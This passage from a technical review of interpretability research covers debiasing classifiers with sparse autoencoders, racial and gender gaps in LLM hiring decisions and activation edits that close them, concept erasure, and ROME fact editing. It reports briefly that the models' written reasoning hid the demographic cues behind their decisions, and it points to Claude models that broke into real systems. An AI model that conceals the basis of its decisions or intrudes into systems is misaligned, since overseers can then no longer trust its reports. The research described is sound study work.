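The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. A gender score of 50 is ideal because it means the answers contain no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Best 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
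| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no balanced data.

Concept bottleneck probing also trains only on the biased set, but a person chooses what to keep instead of what to remove. Marks and colleagues listed 20 relevant words, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activation was to the activation for each word. The classifier's only inputs were those 20 numbers.

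The researchers also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and so had no basis for choosing. Instead, they used the gender labels in the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons with the most influence on gender. Even with the advantage of these labels, occupation accuracy reached only 75.5%. Using the same labels to pick 55 latents gave 88.5%, the same as picking latents by hand, so the human judgements were about as good as the labels.

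The table doesn't show that the repair lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses. Solving the two equations again for SHIFT gives 92.5% on these groups, down from 99.3%, and 84.5% on the other two. Retraining brings these figures to 95.1% and 91.1%. A developer with only the biased data would therefore see accuracy fall, and would have to trust that the change was an improvement.

The experiment tests repair more than discovery, because the researchers had built the fault themselves and knew to look for gender. It's also unclear how much of the repair required looking inside the model, since many of the 67 latents detected gendered pronouns or names. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared ablations in different parts of the model in a later version of the experiment. Occupation accuracy rose from 59% to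 88% with autoencoders in all the layers covered, and to 86% with only the one at the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with others. Most of the gain may therefore come from hiding words like "she" and "Mary", which a developer could also delete from the biographies. Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with deleting such words.

### Features that mix gender with occupation

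The trimming is straightforward only if each feature represents either gender or occupation. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran into this problem in *FIND*, which used an earlier version of the idea. Their networks were small convolutional ones whose last layer received just 30 features. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and ten crowd workers said which class the cloud fitted, if any. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, they disabled it. They then retrained the last layer on the original data.

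One task was to distinguish surgeons from nurses in biographies from the same collection. The workers had firm instructions not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job. Their votes disabled about 11 of the 30 features, and the measured inequality in errors between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

But some remaining features responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which most workers had correctly called relevant to the occupation. The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, whatever else they contained. This reduced the bias further, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.950 with no features disabled to 0.933.

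The second task was detecting abusive language, where classifiers tend to flag harmless texts about women. The workers' votes disabled 12 of the 30 features, but gender bias increased, both on the dataset used to train the networks and on a second dataset, Wikitoxic. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Disabling the 12 features may have made the retrained networks rely more on these, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

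An annotator again removed every feature that involved gender, this time 18 of the 30. Bias fell on both collections, except that the false-positive measure on Wikitoxic stayed close to its original value. The F1 score dropped by 4% on the first collection and 1% on Wikitoxic.

These mixed features pose the same problem as the CLIP heads that represent both the bird and its background. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected their method to work better on representations that separate concepts more cleanly. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce such representations.

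Their votes did help with a less obvious cue. Networks trained to tell Christian from atheist posts in an online forum had learned to associate names such as Keith and Gregg with atheism. Disabling about 14 of the 30 features lowered the F1 score on forum posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere. The researchers had chosen the forum because it was known to contain such cues.

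### Using the task to grade autoencoders

If SHIFT works better when latents separate concepts cleanly, its success can serve as a measure of an autoencoder's quality. Karvonen and colleagues turned it into an automatic test. They defined the score as the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

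The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The researchers replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it the passages that most activated each latent and the words the latent promoted, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the latent was related to gender and to each occupation. They adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they had labelled themselves. Afterwards, its agreement with them was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss relevant latents.

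Better autoencoders made the method simpler to use. Marks and colleagues needed sixteen autoencoders to reach 88%, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with one. They used a newer type called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token.

But a high score does not prove that the latents are meaningful. In a related test, the researchers ablated the latents for one class and checked whether classifiers for other classes were unaffected. An untrained autoencoder with random weights did relatively well when no judge screened its latents. It had about 9,000 latents active at once for activations of 2,304 numbers, so there were many directions to choose from. Removing a concept is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, unless someone also checks what the removed latents respond to.

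An autoencoder may also have no latent for a rare concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, addressed this by continuing an autoencoder's training on text from the relevant subject, using five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier, however, almost eliminated the difference (89.0% against 89.5%).

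The comparison before retraining may also not be quite fair. Muhamed and colleagues used the gender labels in the balanced set to choose which latents to ablate, and occupation accuracy on separate data to choose how many. Their figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained using human judgement, so some of the specialised autoencoder's gain may come from how the latents were selected. The specialised training mattered more when the autoencoders had only an eighth of the latents. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with the general version and 88.5% with the specialised one.

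### Larger models

Pythia-70M is very small, and the fault can look different in a larger model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the classifiers mostly learned occupation from the biased training data. On balanced data, the predictions of the classifier for professors and nurses matched occupation 86% of the time and gender 64%. Changing the number of examples per training step also changed how much the classifier relied on gender.

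The researchers therefore reversed the test, removing occupation to improve the prediction of gender. For architects and journalists, the best result was 94% on gender, with occupation down to 55%. For professors and nurses, it was 83% on gender, with occupation at 65%. Latents that mix nursing with being a woman could explain why gender and occupation were harder to separate for professors and nurses, but so could other differences between the classifiers.

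Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used different settings and obtained Gemma classifiers that did rely on gender. They compared SHIFT with a cheaper method, CircuitLasso, which avoids computing gradients through the language model. For this task, it fits a classifier directly to the latents $z$ at a single layer, with a penalty on the size of the weights $w$:

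$$\min_w \; \text{loss}(y,\, w \cdot z) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. A person inspects the latents with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The table shows occupation accuracy on balanced data.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
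| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

On the largest model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select its latents and SHIFT took 908. Neither figure includes the time a person spends interpreting the latents. The saving in interpretation time is smaller, because CircuitLasso selected 59 latents and SHIFT selected 71.

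Retraining was optional on Pythia but essential on Gemma, where SHIFT alone barely improved on the biased classifier. One likely reason is that ablation leaves the classifier with the wrong threshold. In the surgeon example, the classifier subtracts 3.5 from the combined evidence of occupation and gender. With gender set to zero, a surgeon whose occupation feature is 2 scores 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, or a probability of 18%. The classifier rejects this surgeon because its threshold was set when gender also contributed to the score, and retraining corrects that threshold.

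The other striking result is how well concept bottleneck probing did. Retrained SHIFT beat it by 9.8 points on Pythia, 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and only 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. In the worst group on Gemma-2-9B, the simpler method was slightly ahead, at 91.5% against 90.3%. For a task as easy to describe as telling professors from nurses, someone can write down 20 relevant words in a few minutes, while judging 71 latents takes much longer. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage on a task where no one can list the relevant concepts in advance but a person can still recognise an irrelevant one. These experiments do not include such a task. (They also concern classifiers built on top of a language model. Editing demographic directions in chat models that make hiring decisions is the subject of the next section.)

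### A stock phrase in Tulu 3

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew or suspected what the cue was. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder to look for unknown cues in text, including the text that a model learns from. They ran each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 65,000 latents became active. They then looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

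$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both latents are active. Suppose two latents are each active in 20 of 1,000 documents, and both are active in 15. If they were independent, both would be active in 0.4 documents on average. The formula gives ln(37.5)/−ln(0.015) = 0.86, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always occur together. Most pairs that often occur together are uninteresting, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only those whose descriptions were largely unrelated.

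To check the method, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered these combinations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them unreliably, and its success depended on the order of the texts. In a real collection of internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. A classifier trained on those comments could easily learn the kind of bias that FIND had trouble removing.

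They also searched the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that answers requests. They found that maths prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3's answers, a response pattern the model learned from this data. A user might take the phrase as a sign of doubt about the answer, but the format of the question is enough to produce it.

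The search used Llama's latents, so it does not show how Tulu 3 represents the format. A developer who wanted to remove the habit might not need to know this, because the search also identifies the training examples to change.

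## Race and gender in hiring decisions by language models

The occupation classifier used a language model only for its activations, but employers can also ask a chat model directly whether to interview an applicant. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

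Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested eight chat models on this task. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were open models from Google and Mistral, whose internals anyone can edit. The researchers gave each of 111 real IT résumés four different names, to signal a Black or White man or woman. Only the names and pronouns changed, so any consistent gap in interview rates comes from them.

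Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. On short prompts, the open models' race gaps averaged 2 percentage points or less, which fits earlier studies where such instructions had worked. (The published tables include no prompt without an instruction, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. GPT-4o also favoured women by almost 4 points even on the short prompts.)

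### Realistic details bring the gap back

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to almost 12. The commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Mistral's gap depended heavily on the choice of instruction, and was 4 points with one and 15 with another.

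Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the average race gaps to 0–4 points. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps returned to 5–8 points.

Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they deleted that language. A description of Palantir, with a job in Texas, produced a gap in the same direction. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a similar pattern in another study and suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid bias. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

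The models' written reasoning gave no hint of the gap. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither search found a single mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision with the name. In one pair, it recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" and treated her military and government background as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of that background. (The case of Claude models that broke into real systems returns to the gap between written reasoning and internal state.)

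### Later audits

Other researchers have mostly found the same direction but smaller gaps. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, while human employers in a large field experiment favoured them by 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture, so the results don't show whether newer models would pass the harder test that includes such a description.

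Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics unusually often, citing one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

The pattern is not universal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) ran a modified version of the task on three smaller models and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies in which models favoured women, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

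### Moving activations to a neutral value

To repair the open models, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which sets an activation's component along a chosen direction to a neutral value. They estimated the directions from a separate set of invented decisions about hiring, credit and similar matters. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the average activations at one layer for the two groups, for example texts with White and with Black names. The researchers divided the difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number in the activation, then scaled the result to length 1:

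$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\|\tilde{d}\|}$$

The neutral value $b$ is halfway between the two groups, and the edit moves every activation $v$ to that value:

$$b = \frac{r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u}{2}, \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The model runs with this edit at every layer and every token, once for race and once for gender.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary equally. The average activation is (2.6, 2.8) for one group of names and (1.4, 1.2) for the other. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The averages have projections of 3.8 and 1.8 onto this direction, so the neutral value is their midpoint, 2.8.

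A résumé with a name from the first group produces the activation (4, 2), which extends 4.0 along the direction. The edit subtracts 1.2 times the direction and gives (3.28, 1.04). The same résumé with a name from the second group produces (2.8, 0.4), which extends 2.0 along the direction. The edit adds 0.8 times the direction and also gives (3.28, 1.04). The later layers therefore receive the same numbers for both candidates. In a real model, the two versions would also differ in other directions, so the match would be only approximate.

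A simpler edit would set the component to zero. In the example, this would turn (4, 2) into (1.6, −1.2), which is much further from the original. In early trials, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit achieved

The table shows results with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

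| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. With the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The average size of its gender gap, regardless of which gender it favoured, fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3. Each of these figures is based on 222 decisions per group, so some of the variation is noise. The race results are much more convincing because the original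 gaps were larger.

The edit also changed the overall interview rate. In Mistral, it lowered the rate for Black candidates to roughly the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised the rate for both groups to about 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Closing the gap does not explain an increase above both original rates, so the edit must have affected something besides the comparison between groups.

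The edit clearly worked better than the instructions, but deleting the name and pronouns would make the résumés identical and reduce the gap to zero. The edit is therefore more useful where anonymising fails. Karvonen and Marks tested such a case by removing the names and adding membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory).

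Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit, which used directions estimated from other texts, reversed these gaps and shrank them to 1.0 and 2.1 points. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college, since a preference based only on prestige or location should have survived the edit. The researchers did not compare the edit with fine-tuning or with a control edit along random directions.

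The researchers found the bias by changing prompts and counting answers. They also tried to predict it from the models' internal representations, by estimating how much sparse autoencoder latents contributed to the decision. Models in which more of the important latents represented race or gender seemed to become more biased later, but attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

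### Gender bias traced to neurons and attention heads

Earlier work had looked for the components that carry gender bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics. A drug can affect a patient directly, and indirectly by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. In a language model, the drug corresponds to a change in the text, and the aspirin to a neuron or attention head.

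Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio $y$ of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The researchers measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it has when the word is "man", a method now called activation patching. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

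Vig and colleagues found that a few components carried much of the effect in GPT-2, and that some of these amplified one another. Larger models showed larger effects. However, "man" is male by definition, so the model may also need these components to choose "he" correctly after "man". Locating them is not enough to show that they can be removed safely. Karvonen and Marks edited a direction at every layer, so they did not have to choose components.

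### What linear erasure guarantees

Their edit is closely related to concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute from activations so that a classifier cannot recover it. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until new classifiers fail. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces 35 such rounds with a single projection that removes the direction between the group averages. This hid the attribute about as well and disturbed the remaining information less.

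*LEACE* (2023) gives the reason. If $X$ is the activation and $Z$ the group, linear classifiers can learn nothing about the group exactly when

$$E[X \mid Z = 1] = E[X \mid Z = 0]$$

A linear score's average in a group depends only on that group's average activation. If the two averages are equal, then a classifier trained with any of the usual (convex) measures of error does no better than one that gives everybody the same answer. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations:

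$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the group, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The edit from Karvonen and Marks does not generally meet the condition, because it divides the direction by $\sigma$ but applies the result to activations that have not been rescaled. The averages can therefore still differ.

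Even perfect linear erasure can leave information that a language model's later layers could use to tell groups apart, because those layers are nonlinear. Suppose half of one group has the value −1 and half has +1, while everyone in the other group has 0. Both averages are 0, so a fitted logistic regression would give everyone the same probability, but squaring the value separates the groups perfectly. Linear erasure is also guaranteed only for the data used to fit the edit.

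He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a further limit. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and a linear score gives 10 to qualified people and 0 to everyone else. People with equal qualifications get equal scores, but the group averages are 6 and 4. In general, for a linear score that depends on qualifications alone, the difference is

$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(m_1 - m_0)$$

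where $\pi$ is the share of each group that is qualified, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of qualified and unqualified people. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. If the groups differ in qualifications, the score must either ignore qualifications or treat equally qualified people differently by group.

He and colleagues observed this in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased information about the tube, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative removes the differences between patients with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, and it restored most of the accuracy lost under LEACE in diagnosing a collapsed lung.

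### Which kind of fairness, and which cues

Matched résumés test whether a model treats equally qualified applicants the same, while some definitions of fairness require equal interview rates across groups. When average qualifications differ between groups in a real applicant pool, an employer generally can't meet both standards. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, so an audit of hiring decisions alone would miss the difference in pay.

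A proxy for race, such as a postcode or university, can affect a decision in two ways. If the model uses it to infer race and then responds to race, editing the race direction can help, as it did with the colleges. But if the model favours certain postcodes because they are close to the office, the edit may not change this, even if few Black applicants live there.

"Cultural fit" is a similar case. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research finding that interviewers at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their leisure activities and manner, which disadvantaged applicants from marginalised racial and economic backgrounds. A model that learned to prefer the same hobbies could disadvantage the same groups without representing race.

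### Equal decisions with a race signal inside

A model can also treat groups equally while representing the difference between them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names, although the same model had a 10-point gap in hiring.

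The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White names and added the average difference between Black-name and White-name activations. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. Using differences between names from the same racial group also had much less effect, which suggests that the result depends on race and not on names in general. In another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

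The average difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so steering at 40 times that difference changed the activation by about 40% of its size, far more than changing a name does. The experiment shows that the model can respond to this direction, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Fuentes and Mueller similarly found that an internal measure of a candidate's expertise differed between demographic groups and that steering along it changed hiring rates, although the unsteered rates did not differ significantly between groups.

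Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race with sparse autoencoders and found no latents for it. The information may be spread over many latents, or the dictionaries, with about 16,000 latents, may have been too small. A method like SHIFT, which depends on a person recognising the relevant latents, would have had nothing to remove.

### Attributes nobody thought to check

Direction editing requires someone to specify which attribute to neutralise. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for gender and for the difference between Black and White names, which would not address the age discrimination alleged against Workday. Reducing bias on one attribute can also worsen it on others, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), whose tests included projection-based edits.

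Arcuschin and colleagues automate the search for attributes that influence a model's decisions. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests possible attributes. The system then writes versions of each application with and without each attribute, compares the tested model's decisions, and checks whether its written reasoning mentions the attribute. The system rediscovered the race and gender gaps without being told to look for them. It also found that QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when résumés showed more Spanish ability, although the job description mentioned no language. In loan decisions, both Gemma-3 models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Because the search uses only the tested model's answers and written reasoning, it also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read or edit.

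## Locating a stored fact and editing it

The edits to the hiring models did not depend on finding where in the network the bias arose. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model recalls a particular fact and change the fact by editing the weights there. Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), worked well in their tests, and many later editors build on it. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a model recalls a fact is almost no help in predicting where an edit will succeed.

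### Tracing one fact

GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find which activations carry this fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that requires three kinds of run.

In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, so the model can no longer tell which landmark it is and usually gets the city wrong. They then repeat the corrupted run many times, each time putting back one saved activation at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed. The indirect effect of an activation is the probability it recovers:

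$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For a similar sentence in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, Hase and colleagues report that noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 30.1%, the indirect effect would be 30 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect was the new finding. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there.

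Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at the end of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring an activation in the lowest layers had no effect, which suggests that those layers only identify the subject and that the MLPs above them supply the facts about it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to models that write by filling in masked tokens, and reports that all four models it examined have the same early and late sites as GPT-2.

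### Rewriting one entry in a layer

Meng and colleagues treat the MLP as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the activation into a key $k$, a list of numbers that identifies the subject. Its second half, a weight matrix $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which adds information about the subject to the model's running total.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they need its key and a new value. They get the key $k_*$ by placing 50 short random texts before the name and averaging the results. For the value $v_*$, they search with gradients for an output that makes the model say "Paris" while hardly changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". They then change the weights:

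$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The new weights are the old ones plus a correction. The correction adds the missing part of the layer's output, $v_* - Wk_*$, in proportion to how closely the incoming key resembles the Space Needle's. When the key is $k_*$ itself, the correction adds exactly the missing part, so the layer outputs $v_*$. The correction has rank one because it changes the output along the same direction for every key.

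The matrix $C$, which records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia, reduces the edit's effect on other facts. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another landmark's is (1, 0). Without $C$, the other landmark would receive half of the correction. But if the first number is usually large and the second usually small, with mean squares of 9 and 1, using $C$ reduces that share to (1/9)/(1/9 + 1), or 10%, because the edit then depends mostly on the second number, which is more distinctive of the Space Needle.

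To test ROME, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table shows the results, in percent, of inserting 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL. Success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalisation is the same measure for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one.

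| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. However, edits worked in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question asking for Seattle's iconic landmark.

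ROME worked best when applied at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, and its edits generalised best at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts are stored in the locations identified by tracing.

### Comparing the trace with the edit, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made it separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked.

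They edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If tracing shows where to edit, this score should be higher at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For changing a fact in GPT-J, the layer that works best on average is therefore a better choice than the layer where that fact was traced.

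ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so its results alone may have left little for causal tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted name, a task that copies the setup of causal tracing and has little practical use.

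Their explanation is that one layer can override the others, because a large enough addition to the running total at that layer can outweigh what five or ten others contributed. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. The researchers admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage.

### What a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact when it runs normally, while an editor needs to know where a change would work best. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, but this difference means that a successful edit isn't evidence that the trace was right.

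*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains in more detail how an edit can succeed in the wrong layer. An MLP's key has many more dimensions than its output, so many directions in the key have no effect on the output. Some of these directions still distinguish one subject from another. A rank-one edit can connect such a direction to one that affects the answer but is normally inactive, creating a pathway the model was not using. In GPT-2 XL, an intervention on a single direction closely imitated ROME in layers 20 to 35. Removing the part of that direction that does not itself affect the output reduced the rewrite score to below 0.001. Such directions probably exist in most middle-layer MLPs, whether or not those MLPs help to recall the fact.

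The problem extends beyond facts and ROME. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an earlier finding that 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads control whether it answers truthfully. The 16 heads were chosen using probes, and steering them made the answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads, the usual control, did much less, which seemed to support the finding.

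They then trained the best possible edit at each location instead of using a simple steering vector. The best edits to random heads were often as good as the best edits to the chosen ones, and both roughly matched training the whole model. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own, although none had high probe accuracy. The original control had failed because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, which gave the chosen heads an advantage.

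### When the location does matter

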